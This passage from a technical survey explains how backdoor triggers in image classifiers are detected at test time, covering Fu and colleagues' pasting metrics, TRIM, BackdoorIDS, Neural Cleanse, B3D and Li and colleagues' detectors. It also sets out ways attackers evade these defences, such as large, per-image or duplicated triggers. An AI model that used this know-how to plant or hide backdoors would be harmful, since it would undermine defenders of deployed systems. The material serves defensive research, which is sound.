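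Let *z* be the incoming image, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ the clean images and *f* the network's label. Write *a*→*b* for the image made by pasting the central rectangle of *a* over that of *b*. The first metric, robustness, is the share of clean images that take the incoming image's label when its centre covers theirs:

*r* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ **1**{*f*(*z*→*x*ᵢ) = *f*(*z*)},

where **1** equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Three more metrics have the same form with a different statement. Weakness is the share of clean images that keep their own label after the pasting. Sensitivity and inverse sensitivity reverse the direction, pasting the centres of the clean images onto the incoming one.

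The table gives idealised values for a CIFAR-10 network with the white-square backdoor and three clean images per class. The rectangle covers 80% of the image's height and width, so it stops about three pixels short of each edge and leaves out the square in the corner. The example assumes that the rectangle contains the whole cat and that the square always triggers the backdoor.

| Metric | Statement | Clean cat, labelled "cat" | Cat with white square, labelled "horse" |
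|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | *f*(*z*→*x*ᵢ) = *f*(*z*) | 1 | 0 |
| Weakness | *f*(*z*→*x*ᵢ) = *f*(*x*ᵢ) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sensitivity | *f*(*x*ᵢ→*z*) = *f*(*z*) | 0.1 | 1 |
| Inverse sensitivity | *f*(*x*ᵢ→*z*) = *f*(*x*ᵢ) | 1 | 0.1 |

Sensitivity exposes the trigger most directly. The model still labels the triggered picture "horse" when a truck or a ship covers most of it, because the square is still in the corner. Robustness also differs, but in an unexpected direction. The pasted centre contains a cat and no square, so the model labels the clean images "cat" rather than "horse", the label it gave the incoming image.

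The values would be very different if the attacker had put the square in the middle of the image. A rectangle with 10% of the height and width would then copy the square and little else. Robustness would be 1 for the triggered image and about 0.1 for the clean one, and weakness would be 0.1 and about 1, respectively. A high value of one metric is not suspicious in itself, so the detector has to learn which values are normal for clean images at each size of rectangle.

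#### Why Fu and colleagues added noise

A rectangle can separate a patch from the rest of the picture, but it cannot separate a faint change that runs through the whole image. Fu and colleagues found that the first four metrics could perform very poorly on such triggers, and on one warp they did little better than chance. They therefore added a fifth metric, noise invariance, which is the share of noisy copies that keep the original label:

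*Inv* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ **1**{*f*(*z* + ε*ᵢ*) = *f*(*z*)}.

Here ε*ᵢ* is random noise from a normal distribution, added to every pixel. Fu and colleagues use 16 noise variances from 0.001 to 3. They expect some level of noise to break the trigger but leave the ordinary object recognisable, so that a triggered image loses its label while a clean one keeps it. STRIP relies on the opposite effect. In their test with warped traffic signs, noise invariance for clean images fell as the noise grew, while for triggered images it fell at first and then rose. The metric also helped detect some patch triggers, because noise can damage a small pattern too.

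#### From five metrics to one verdict

Each metric gives a list of 16 numbers, one for each rectangle size or noise level. Fu and colleagues pass each list to its own novelty detector, which learns from clean examples and flags anything unlike them. They use Local Outlier Factor, which counts a new point as an outlier if the area around it is much emptier of examples than the areas around its neighbours. A sixth detector of the same kind combines the scores from the other five. All six train on the same 30 clean images.

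The combination matters for controlling false alarms. When Fu and colleagues counted an image as triggered if any one of the five detectors flagged it, they caught more than 90% of triggered images for most attacks, but reported only that the false positive rate was below 30% in most cases. The sixth detector gave a better balance between detection and false alarms. They set its threshold a number of standard deviations below the mean clean score, and adjusted that number by checking the false positive rate on another 100 clean images. The full procedure therefore used 130 clean images rather than 30.

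They tested the method on networks trained with triggers added to 15% of the training images in each class. The results for small patches were good:

| Trigger | AUROC, five metrics | AUROC, STRIP | Triggered images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square, traffic signs | 0.969 | 0.932 | 98.1% | 3.0% |
| Patch in random positions, traffic signs | 0.988 | 0.845 | 99.8% | 1.0% |
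| One central pixel, digits | 0.989 | 0.782 | 92.6% | 1.1% |
| One pixel in each corner, digits | 0.953 | 0.937 | 100% | 5.3% |
| Two separate pixels, digits | 0.965 | 0.959 | 94.1% | 1.4% |

The last two columns are for the five-metric method. Its advantage over STRIP was large for the central pixel and the moving patch but small for the others. Fu and colleagues note that blending can destroy some triggers, whereas pasting a region copies its pixels unchanged. But STRIP did better on traffic signs in Gao and colleagues' tests, so the lower score here may partly reflect a different setup.

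The metrics contribute unequally. With a pair of sunglasses as the trigger in a face-recognition network, the full method had an AUROC of 0.986. Removing the robustness metric reduced this to 0.571, while removing any one of the others left it between 0.895 and 0.937. Using corner regions as well as central ones made little difference to the overall results, but it greatly improved the weakness detector for some triggers.

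Working without weights or probabilities requires many more classifications. Under the formulas, each of the 16 settings requires 30 pastes in each direction and 30 noisy copies, for a total of 1,440 classifications per incoming image, compared with at most 75 for TeCo. The method would be expensive for a defender who pays for each query.

Fu and colleagues also tried the method on a digit network without a backdoor. The network's accuracy on clean images fell from 98.95% to 95.86% when they rejected the images the detector flagged. A defender who wrongly suspected this network of having a backdoor would therefore lose about 3 percentage points of accuracy.

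### Removing one region at a time

A defender can also cover or replace a region of an image and see whether the label changes. According to *SecurityNet* (2023), the 2019 detector NEO replaces a region of the incoming image and, if the label changes, pastes the original region onto test images to see whether it affects them too. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020) argues that such checks assume a single trigger that works on every image. It proposes an attack that gives each image its own trigger, which does not work on other images.

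*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents TRIM, a method that leaves out the pasting step. TRIM uses only the network's labels and needs no clean images. It divides the incoming image into regions with the general-purpose Segment Anything Model (SAM), then removes one region at a time and fills the gap with plausible content (inpainting). If the network gives the altered image a different label, TRIM flags the region. After checking the candidates, it inpaints all the flagged regions together in the original image and returns the network's label for the repaired version.

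In one example, a yellow square makes the network label a picture of a cassette player as a tench, a kind of fish. Removing a red object, a black box, a computer mouse, a piece of paper or the base of a monitor does not change the label, but removing the yellow square changes it to "cassette player".

The pasting step that TRIM omits also guards against false alarms. SentiNet would pass the earlier image of a small airplane in a plain sky, where the airplane covers 6×6 pixels, or 3.5% of the image. When TRIM fills this area with sky, the network has no airplane to recognise and will probably give another label. TRIM then flags the airplane as a trigger and removes it. The label of a clean photograph should depend on its object, so a change of label after the object is removed is weak evidence of a backdoor.

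To address this problem, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy exclude from repair any region larger than 25% of the image, because it is probably the main object or the background. This protects a cat that fills the frame but not a small airplane. They chose the limit by experiment. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate after repair was 7.5% with a limit of 10%, about 2% with limits of 20% and 30%, and 8.5% with no limit. A limit that is too low can exclude the trigger, while a high one exposes more of the ordinary content to repair.

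Excessive repair can sharply reduce accuracy on clean images. In a separate test by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy on part of ImageNet-10, a ten-class set of larger photographs, clean accuracy was 79.1% without the defence, 78.5% when 15% of candidate regions were eligible for repair, and 37.4% when 75% were eligible.

#### Remembering earlier regions

To avoid repeating work, TRIM keeps a cache of regions it has already checked. A separate network turns each region into a list of features *z*. The similarity of two regions is exp(−γ‖*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ‖²), which is 1 for identical features and approaches 0 as the features differ more, at a rate set by γ. If a new region's similarity to a cached region is above 0.9, TRIM reuses the cached result. After 1,000 images, 10% of candidate regions on CIFAR-10 and 28% on ImageNet-10 still needed inpainting.

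The cache can also spread mistakes. If TRIM wrongly flags one small airplane, it may treat similar airplanes as triggers without testing them. In the same ImageNet-10 test, loosening the similarity threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 reduced clean accuracy from 73.1% to 24.9% and raised the attack success rate after repair from 6.4% to 11.8%.

#### Running time

Much of the running time depends on the inpainting method. For large photographs, TRIM uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator, which took 5.87 seconds per inpainting on a high-end graphics card. A lighter method, which fills the gap from neighbouring pixels, took 0.020 seconds. Segmentation added 0.53 seconds with the full version of SAM and 0.022 seconds with a smaller version.

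An ImageNet-10 image had about 50 candidate regions. Running Stable Diffusion separately on each would take about five minutes, but Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report an average of about 7 seconds per image, so they must have processed many regions together or skipped many of them. Seven seconds is still too slow for most live video, and they describe the method as adjustable rather than always real-time.

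#### Repair is not the same as detection

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy mainly report how often the attack still succeeds after repair. For BadNets attacks with a 3×3 trigger, the success rate fell from 97.2% to 3.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.0% to 6.0% on ImageNet-10. Clean accuracy also fell, from 91.3% to 87.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.1% to 78.7% on ImageNet-10. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32×32 to 224×224 pixels to make segmentation easier, which turns a 3×3 square into a 21×21 one.

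These figures measure how the network labels images after repair, not how often TRIM detects a trigger. If TRIM repairs a triggered image of a cat and the network then labels it "dog" rather than the attacker's target, the attack success rate falls even though the label is still wrong. A defence that altered every image could also have a very low attack success rate and be useless as a detector. The fall in clean accuracy partly reflects the damage to clean images, but it misses unnecessary repairs that leave the label correct.

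The few direct measurements are less impressive. Detection accuracy for BadNets patches stayed above 82% as the poisoned share of the training data varied from 5% to 20%, while attack success after repair ranged from 3.0% to 5.9%. False positive rates are available for only four less common attacks and range from 2.9% to 6.2%. One of these attacks gives each image its own trigger. TRIM reduced that attack's success rate from 98.1% to 16.3%, a much weaker result than for ordinary patches. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy note that such triggers rarely match anything in the cache and are harder to isolate.

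Removing one region at a time can also miss an image with two triggers. If an attacker puts a white square in two corners and either is enough to produce "horse", removing one leaves the other in place. The label doesn't change, so TRIM flags neither. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge that triggers can hide one another like this, although attack success still fell from 91.6% to 3.5% in their test with two separate triggers. Pasting avoids this problem because each square still works when copied to a clean image. SentiNet detected 99.2% of successful attacks that used two adversarial patches at once.

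#### Masking more and more of the image

*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead removes content cumulatively, so a second copy of the trigger would not stay in place throughout the test. The method works on vision encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that other models use. It divides the image into a 16×16 grid, masks the 256 patches one at a time in random order and records the embedding at each step. It excludes the last quarter of the sequence, because by then even a clean image has lost so much content that its embedding changes sharply.

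While the trigger is intact, it largely determines the embedding, so masking other parts of the image has little effect. Once masking disables the trigger, the embedding jumps to one that reflects the image's ordinary content. Huang and colleagues expect a clean image's embedding to change more gradually. They multiply the average distance between the first five embeddings by a fixed factor and use the result as the radius for a clustering algorithm. If the embeddings form more than one cluster, they flag the image.

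Each image therefore serves as its own baseline, so the defender needs no clean reference images. But the small airplane could also cause a false alarm here. Masking the sky would barely change the embedding, while masking the airplane could change it abruptly, as masking a trigger would.

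## How can a reconstructed trigger be used to flag incoming images?

The tests described so far start without any knowledge of the trigger, so most of them need many extra classifications for every incoming image. A defender can instead reconstruct the trigger once, before the model goes into service, and then check each image for signs of it. This is possible because the network contains the rule the attacker planted. If a small white square makes the network classify any picture as a "horse", a search for small patterns with that effect should find the square, or at least a pattern that works equally well.

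### Searching for a trigger for each label

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), an influential trigger inversion method, treats each label in turn as the possible target because the defender doesn't know which one the attacker chose. For each label, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network give that label to clean images of the other classes.

The search uses the patch formula given earlier, with a mask *m* and a pattern *p*, but lets each mask value lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For a label *t*, it minimises

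Σ*ₓ* ℓ(*t*, *f*((1 − *m*)⊙*x* + *m*⊙*p*)) + λ|*m*|

over all masks and patterns, where the sum runs over the clean images *x*. The loss ℓ is small when the network confidently gives the label *t* to the altered image. The term |*m*|, called the L1 norm, is the sum of all the mask values, and λ sets how heavily it counts. The white 3×3 square has a mask norm of 9.

The penalty on the mask is essential because the search could otherwise cover the whole picture with a photograph of a horse, which any network would label "horse". The method adjusts λ during the search to keep the pattern as small as possible while still working on more than 99% of the clean images. It improves the mask and pattern step by step by calculating how a slight change to each value would affect the total, which requires the network's weights.

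To make the network classify a cat or a truck as an ordinary label such as "ship", the pattern has to add features the network associates with ships, which usually takes many pixels. The network already assigns the attacker's label to images containing the trigger, so the smallest pattern that works for that label can be no larger than the trigger. Wang and colleagues therefore look for a label whose mask is much smaller than the others.

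### The anomaly index

To decide whether a mask is unusually small, Neural Cleanse compares its norm with the median norm over all labels. It measures the normal spread with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the norms from their own median. The anomaly index of a label with norm *n* is

|*n* − median| / (1.4826 × MAD).

Multiplying by 1.4826 makes the MAD equal to the standard deviation when the values follow a normal distribution. The method flags a label if its index is above 2 and its mask's norm is below the median, since an unusually large mask is not suspicious.

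Suppose that the search on a CIFAR-10 network gives these norms for the ten labels: 90, 94, 96, 100, 100, 102, 104, 20, 106 and 110. The norm of 20 belongs to class 7, "horse". The median norm is 100, and the distances from it are 10, 6, 4, 0, 0, 2, 4, 80, 6 and 10. The median distance is 5, so the anomaly index is each distance divided by 1.4826 × 5, or about 7.4. "Horse" has an index of 80/7.4, or about 10.8, and the method flags it. The label with a norm of 90 has an index of only 1.3.

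An ordinary standard deviation would give a much weaker signal, because the outlier increases the standard deviation. The ten norms have a mean of 92.2 and a standard deviation of 24.7, so "horse" is only 2.9 standard deviations below the mean.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks. They planted four of the backdoors themselves, using a white square that covered about 1% of the image. The other two were face-recognition networks backdoored with the Trojan Attack, an earlier method in which the attacker designs a trigger to excite particular neurons strongly. Those triggers covered 7% of the image. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and the matching clean networks were all below 2.

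The index also flagged 23 harmless labels in a face network with 1,283 labels. This is not surprising, since a normal distribution would put about 29 of them (2.3%) more than two standard deviations below the mean. By the same calculation, about one in five clean networks with ten labels would raise a false alarm. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2021) ran Neural Cleanse with a slightly extended rule for outliers in *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data*. It wrongly flagged 8 of 50 clean CIFAR-10 networks but none of 43 clean traffic-sign networks, so the normal distribution is only a rough guide.

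The index cannot work when a network has only two labels, such as healthy and diseased tissue. The median lies halfway between the two norms, so both are the same distance from it and the MAD equals that distance. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* that the index is then always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, so the defender would never get a warning.

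The search is slow but happens only once. It took an average of 14.6 seconds per label on the 1,283-label face network, or 5.2 hours in all. Wang and colleagues reduced this to 1.3 hours by stopping the search once the ranking of the labels had settled, then completing it only for the 100 most suspicious labels and 100 random ones.

### From judging a model to judging an image

This kind of inspection tells the defender whether the model appears to be backdoored, and gives a target label and a reconstructed trigger pattern. The verdict on the model doesn't identify which images carry the trigger, but in an all-to-one attack the target label reduces the number of images to check. If the target label is "horse", an image that the network labels "ship" cannot be a successful attack, so the defender needs to check only the images labelled "horse". These make up about a tenth of clean traffic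 if the ten classes are equally common.

The obvious next step would be to look for the reconstructed pattern in those images. This is unreliable, because a pattern can work perfectly as a trigger without looking like the one the attacker used. Wang and colleagues compared the original and reconstructed triggers in their six networks:

| Network | Mask norm, original | Mask norm, reconstructed | Overlap of neurons |
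|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 | 0.81 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 | 0.89 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 | 0.58 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171.1 | 0.78 |
| Trojan Attack, square | 3,481 | 311.2 | 0.10 |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0.12 |

Every reconstructed trigger made its network misclassify more than 97.5% of images. For the first four networks, the reconstructed trigger was also in the same place as the original and looked roughly similar, although some pixels were missing and many had the wrong colour. For the two Trojan Attack networks, it was elsewhere in the image and looked different.

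The reconstructed trigger can differ from the attacker's because the optimisation rewards a pattern for being effective and small, not for resembling the original. If a third of the attacker's square is enough to activate the backdoor, the size penalty removes the rest. The network may also have learned the trigger imprecisely, so that a slightly different colour or shape works better than the original.

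A reconstructed trigger can also differ from the attacker's in position. Dong and colleagues moved the single-pixel triggers of five CIFAR-10 networks to every position in the image and measured the success rate at each. Many positions worked besides the one used in training. A search can settle on any of them, so the pixel it finds may be far from the one in the attacker's images. Training on randomly shifted and flipped images probably increases the number of working positions, because the trigger then appears in more places during training.

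For the same reason, a defender can't repair an image by subtracting the reconstructed pattern from it. If the attacker's square is in the bottom right corner and the reconstructed one is in the top left, subtraction damages a clean part of the image and leaves the trigger in place.

### Watching the neurons that the pattern excites

A reconstructed trigger may look different from the original but still have similar effects inside the network. Wang and colleagues used this similarity to build a filter for incoming images. They added the reconstructed trigger to clean images and found the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer whose outputs increased the most. For each incoming image, the filter averages the outputs of these neurons and flags the image if the average exceeds a threshold, which the defender sets using clean images.

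On the traffic-sign network, the average was 43 for clean images, 270 for images with the reconstructed trigger and 304 for images with the attacker's original square. The neurons that the defender found using the reconstruction therefore responded even more strongly to the original trigger.

Wang and colleagues tested the filter on equal numbers of clean and triggered images. At a false positive rate of 5%, it missed fewer than 1.63% of triggered images on each of the four networks whose trigger was a white square. When the trigger was a square of randomly coloured pixels instead, it missed fewer than 0.01%.

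The filter did worse on the two Trojan Attack networks, missing 4.3% of triggered images on one and 28.5% on the other at the same false positive rate. Stricter thresholds made the miss rates much higher. The filter probably did worse on these networks because it mostly monitored neurons that mattered less to the attacker's trigger. The last column of the table measures the overlap between the 1% of neurons most affected by the original trigger and the 1% most affected by the reconstructed one, as the number of neurons in both groups divided by the number in either. A value of 0.10 means that the two groups share only about a fifth of their members.

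A false positive rate of 5% is also high for a system in regular use. A filter applied to all traffic would flag one clean image in twenty, though restricting it to images that the model assigns the target label would reduce false alarms.

### Adding the pattern and comparing the outputs

Dong and colleagues designed B3D (black-box backdoor detection) to invert triggers without access to the network's weights. It minimises the same quantity as Neural Cleanse but needs only the class probabilities that the network returns.

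B3D gives each pixel a probability of belonging to the mask. At each step, it draws 50 random masks from these probabilities, applies each one to a batch of clean images and records the loss. It raises a pixel's probability if the masks that include it tend to have lower losses. It adjusts the colours similarly, by adding random noise to the pattern 50 times and moving the pattern towards the versions with lower losses. After many steps, the probabilities approach 0 or 1 and define a mask.

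Because B3D draws masks of only zeros and ones, it can't lower its penalty by spreading a very faint mask over a large area, as Neural Cleanse can. For example, a mask value of 0.01 at every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image adds up to 10.2, about the same as a solid 3×3 square. Dong and colleagues blame such faint masks for many of Neural Cleanse's false alarms. On 150 backdoored and 50 clean CIFAR-10 networks, B3D classified 97.5% correctly and Neural Cleanse 95.0%. B3D wrongly flagged 2 of the clean networks, and Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 8.

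To check an incoming image *x*, B3D adds the reconstructed pattern to make a second image *x*⁺ and compares the network's outputs for the two. If *f*ᵢ is the probability of class *i*, the score is

*S*(*x*) = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) ln(*f*ᵢ(*x*)/*f*ᵢ(*x*⁺)).

B3D adds the reconstructed trigger to each incoming image and scores the image by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output probabilities before and after. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Adding the trigger to a clean image of a cat changes the label from "cat" to "horse", so the score is high. A cat image that already carries the trigger is labelled "horse" both before and after, so the score is low. B3D therefore treats a low score as suspicious.

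The table shows how this works, using invented probabilities for a network whose target label is "horse".

| Incoming image | Output | Output with pattern added | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | 98% cat, 1% horse, 1% other | 1% cat, 98% horse, 1% other | 4.4 |
| Cat with trigger | 1% cat, 98% horse, 1% other | 1% cat, 98% horse, 1% other | 0 |
| Clean horse | 1% cat, 98% horse, 1% other | 1% cat, 98% horse, 1% other | 0 |

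The test gives a real horse (last row) the same score as a triggered image, because the network labels both "horse" with and without the pattern. The defender needs the test to tell these two cases apart, so this is a serious weakness. The first row is of little practical use, because the defender already knows that an image labelled "cat" is not a successful attack on this network.

Dong and colleagues nevertheless reported high AUROCs, averaging 0.996 on CIFAR-10, 0.995 on traffic signs and 0.981 on a ten-class subset of ImageNet across all the backdoored networks. STRIP scored 0.933, 0.494 and 0.713 in the same experiments. The output test worked about equally well with patterns from Neural Cleanse, scoring 0.995, 0.996 and 0.981.

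This success is partly due to the fact that nine-tenths of a balanced CIFAR-10 test set comes from other classes, whose images are easy to pass. But if the method separated triggered images from real target-class images no better than chance, its AUROC on such a test set could not exceed 0.95. The reported score is higher, so either the clean images included few from the target class, or small differences in confidence separated most target-class images from triggered ones in these networks. Dong and colleagues don't report results for the target class separately, so we can't tell which.

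### Comparing features with those of each class

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *Test-Time Detection of Backdoor Triggers for Poisoned Deep Neural Networks*, identified this weakness in B3D and designed a detector to separate triggered images from real target-class ones. It checks images one at a time as they arrive, and only those that the network assigns the target label *t*.

The detector relies on the features in the network's second-to-last layer, the numbers that the final layer turns into class scores. The network may label both an airplane with the trigger and a real truck as "truck", but the two images usually activate different neurons. For instance, the truck activates neurons that respond to wheels and cargo boxes, while the airplane activates neurons that respond to the trigger and some that respond to airplane features.

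Before the model goes into service, the defender adds the reconstructed pattern to clean reference images of every class except the target class. The defender runs these images and unaltered target-class images through the network, records their features, and fits a Gaussian mixture (a probability distribution built from several bell curves) to the features of each class. With CIFAR-10 and the target label "truck", this gives one distribution for airplanes with the pattern, one for cats with the pattern and so on, plus one for ordinary trucks.

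When an image arrives with the label "truck", the detector calculates how likely its features are under each of the ten distributions. If the distribution for ordinary trucks fits best, the image passes. Otherwise, the detector flags the image and names the class whose distribution fits best as its probable true class.

Suppose there is only one feature, with a standard deviation of 1 in every class. Ordinary trucks have a mean of 0, airplanes with the pattern have a mean of 4, and cats with the pattern have a mean of 8. An image labelled "truck" with a value of 3.5 is about 400 times as likely under the airplane distribution as under the truck distribution, so the detector flags it as a probable airplane. The detector picks the distribution that fits best, so it needs no threshold.

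#### The comparison on CIFAR-10

Li and colleagues compared four detectors on 18-layer CIFAR-10 networks, using "truck" as the target label. They tried three triggers: a faint chessboard pattern over the whole image, a single altered pixel and a white 3×3 square. For the single-class attack, they added the trigger to 1,000 airplane images in the training set. For the multi-class attack, they added it to 100 images from each of the nine classes other than "truck". Each trigger made its network classify at least 94% of images from the source classes as "truck".

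Each cell shows the true positive rate followed by the false positive rate, in percent. The false positive rate is the share of real trucks flagged.

| Attack and trigger | Li and colleagues | Neural Cleanse | B3D | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-class, chessboard | 99.2 / 0 | 98.6 / 4.9 | 7.9 / 5.1 | 8.2 / 5.3 |
| Single-class, pixel | 98.1 / 0 | 80.9 / 5.4 | 53.3 / 10.7 | 13.3 / 5.9 |
| Single-class, white square | 98.5 / 0 | 0 / 5.2 | 0.1 / 5.0 | 0.9 / 5.9 |
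| Multi-class, chessboard | 100.0 / 0 | 99.6 / 5.3 | 98.7 / 99.6 | 2.2 / 5.6 |
| Multi-class, pixel | 94.5 / 0 | 90.4 / 5.1 | 18.1 / 5.2 | 15.6 / 5.9 |
| Multi-class, white square | 99.9 / 0 | 86.4 / 5.2 | 5.4 / 5.1 | 0.1 / 6.3 |

Li and colleagues' detector caught at least 94.5% of triggered images in every test and flagged none of the 900 real trucks left for testing, so its false positive rate could be small but is unlikely to be large. The thresholds do not explain its advantage over the other three detectors, because Li and colleagues tried various thresholds for those three and used the best result at a false positive rate of about 5%, which a real defender could not do.

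B3D's results fit the explanation above. Flagging 5% of images at random would catch 5% of the triggered ones, and B3D caught about that share or less on both white-square attacks. Against the multi-class chessboard, it caught nearly every triggered image only by flagging nearly every truck.

The Neural Cleanse filter did much better, but its results varied. It caught 86.4% of triggered images when the white-square attack used images from nine classes and none when it used only airplanes. According to Li and colleagues, its performance depends heavily on the choice of neurons and threshold. In the single-class case, the chosen neurons probably responded more strongly to real trucks than to the attacker's square.

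STRIP's failure is harder to explain, because Gao and colleagues found that it separated triggered from clean images perfectly on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues say STRIP is sensitive to the network design and works better in its original settings. They also gave the incoming image a weight of 0.5 in each blend, which made the white square half transparent and may have stopped the trigger from working.

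#### Naming the true class, and results on other data

The detector was less accurate at identifying the true class of triggered images (63% to 89%) than at detecting them. Neural Cleanse's best results were higher, at 81% to 94%, but it retrains the network on a tenth of the original training set, which a defender rarely has. Its accuracy also depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, and ranged from 11% to 81% on the multi-class white square.

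Features from the layers closest to the output work best. Features from earlier layers gave nearly the same true positive rates, but four convolutional layers further back, the false positive rate on the multi-class white square rose to 8.5% and the true class became harder to identify.

On handwritten digits, the detector caught every triggered image and flagged at most 0.33% of clean ones. On photographs of clothing, it caught at least 99.5% of triggered images and flagged at most 1.3% of clean ones. On the faces of 20 people, it caught at least 98.6% of triggered images but flagged one in seven clean ones, with only five clean reference images per class to fit the distributions. This false positive rate is uncertain because few clean images of the target person were available for testing.

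#### A corrected copy of the network

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, later used the reconstructed trigger to make a corrected copy of the network without changing its trained weights. The trigger shifts the outputs of many neurons in a consistent direction. For each neuron, they compare the outputs on clean images with those on copies carrying the reconstructed pattern, then find a simple rescaling that cancels the shift.

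When the original network gives an image the target label, the corrected copy classifies the image as well. If the copy gives a different label, the method flags the image and uses the copy's label as the answer. Only images given the target label need this extra classification. The main practical advantage of trigger inversion is that most of the computation happens during the initial inspection.

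### What must go right before the first image arrives

This method takes little computation at run time, but it can flag images only after the inspection has found a backdoor in the model and identified the right target label. Li and colleagues' 2021 comparison covers only cases where both steps succeeded, so its true positive rates exclude models that the inspection missed. STRIP and the other output-link tests don't need this inspection and can run on any model.

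An error in the inspection affects every image, because the image detector runs only if the inspection finds a backdoor. If the inspection finds 90% of backdoored models and the detector then catches 98% of triggered images, the average detection rate is about 88%, but one in ten defenders with a backdoored model catches no triggered images at all.

The inspection usually succeeds with small patches on CIFAR-10. In Dong and colleagues' tests on 150 backdoored networks, Neural Cleanse identified only the correct target label in 136, the correct label along with at least one other in 12, and missed the backdoor in 2. An extra label means checking more images, but it is not always a mistake. Dong and colleagues confirmed that one network had a working trigger for a label the attacker had not targeted.

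Trigger reconstruction can fail in deeper networks even when the trigger is small. Qiu and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on four large network designs and two datasets, with a trigger that covered 3.5% of the image. Of the eight combinations, it correctly separated the clean network from the backdoored one in only one, flagged both networks in two, and flagged neither in five. The patterns reconstructed from the deeper networks looked more like ordinary images of the target class than like the trigger.

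The anomaly index can also fail when the search succeeds. Wang and colleagues planted a separate trigger for each of several labels in a traffic-sign network. Once more than 8 of the 43 labels had a trigger, small masks were no longer unusual enough for the index to flag reliably, although the search still recovered the correct triggers. When nine triggers led to the same label, a single search found only one of them. A filter built from that search would catch the other eight only if they activated similar neurons.

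A reconstructed trigger may be too inaccurate to use even when the target label is correct. In *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023) gave Neural Cleanse the correct label for CIFAR-10 networks backdoored with a 3×3 patch, then retrained the networks to ignore the trigger it reconstructed. The real trigger still worked on 28% of images on average, with large differences between networks, compared with 6.7% or less in the original Neural Cleanse tests. These figures measure repair, but a filter built from the same reconstruction would have the same mismatch with the real trigger.

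The choice of search method also matters. Li and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to reconstruct the pixel and the white square, but they reconstructed the chessboard with a method designed for faint changes to the whole image. Their detector can use a pattern from either method. A defender who doesn't know the type of trigger would have to run both searches and decide which result to trust.

Newer searches relax some of these requirements. *DeBackdoor* (2025) needs neither weights nor gradients. It uses simulated annealing, which tries random changes to a candidate trigger and sometimes accepts a worse one early on to avoid getting stuck. It returns a verdict on the model, plus the target label and candidate trigger that an image detector needs.

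Every search is limited to the kinds of trigger that its formula can describe. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) illustrates this with spiking networks, whose neurons exchange pulses over time. Its trigger alters the timing of the pulses, but the standard version of Neural Cleanse searches only for patterns that stay constant over time, so the experiment also included a version that searches over time. In image classifiers, the same limit applies to large triggers and style changes, which a small mask describes badly, and to triggers made separately for each image, which Abbasi and colleagues say substantially weaken inversion-based detectors. All-to-all attacks cause a different problem because the target label depends on the source class, so the defender has to search for each pair of source and target classes.

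## What goes wrong when the trigger is large?

Trigger inversion finds the attacker's label by looking for an unusually small pattern, so it can fail when the trigger is large. Some tests on the model's output detect triggers that cover the whole image, and when others miss such triggers, the cause is often something other than their size.

### Why a large trigger hides the target label

In the earlier CIFAR-10 example of Neural Cleanse, the attacker's label, "horse", had a mask norm of 20, against 90 to 110 for the clean labels. Suppose the attacker uses a larger white square and the search recovers it exactly, so the mask norm equals the number of pixels in the square. The median norm stays at 100, and the anomaly index for "horse", which must exceed 2 for the label to be flagged, changes as follows.

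| White square | Share of image | Mask norm | Anomaly index | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 0.9% | 9 | 12.3 | Yes |
| 6×6 | 3.5% | 36 | 8.6 | Yes |
| 8×8 | 6.3% | 64 | 4.9 | Yes |
| 9×9 | 7.9% | 81 | 2.6 | Yes |
| 10×10 | 9.8% | 100 | 0 | No |

The 10×10 square works as well as the 3×3 one and makes the model label every picture "horse". But it takes as many pixels as an ordinary pattern that makes the model label cats and trucks "ship", and the index compares only sizes, so it can't distinguish the two.

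If the attacker enlarges the square further, the mask stops growing. The search can always build a pattern from ordinary horse features, with a mask size of about 100 in this example, and the size penalty makes it choose that pattern over a 16×16 square, which has a mask size of 256. The defender then has neither the target label nor a pattern that resembles the trigger, so an image detector based on the reconstruction cannot work.

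In real networks, detection often works on larger triggers than this calculation suggests, because part of a trigger may be enough to activate the backdoor. Neural Cleanse detected the two Trojan Attack networks this way, reconstructing masks far smaller than the original triggers. The index therefore depends on the size of the smallest pattern that activates the backdoor.

### The sizes at which inversion fails

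Wang and colleagues tested how large a trigger Neural Cleanse could detect on traffic signs by enlarging a white square trigger from 4×4 pixels (1.6% of the image) to 16×16 (25%). The reconstructed mask grew with the square. Beyond 14×14 pixels, or 19% of the image, the mask was about as large as those of the clean labels, and the anomaly index fell below the detection threshold. The largest detectable trigger covered 18% of the image on handwritten digits and 39% on the face network with 1,283 labels.

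Wang and colleagues attribute these differences to the clean labels. When there are more labels, a pattern has to change more of the image to move every picture into one class, so the masks for clean labels are larger and a large trigger is still small by comparison. The face network fits this explanation, but the limit was almost the same for ten digits as for 43 traffic signs, so the number of labels is only a rough guide.

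These results concern verdicts on whole models. Wang and colleagues don't report how well their neuron filter detects individual images with the larger triggers.

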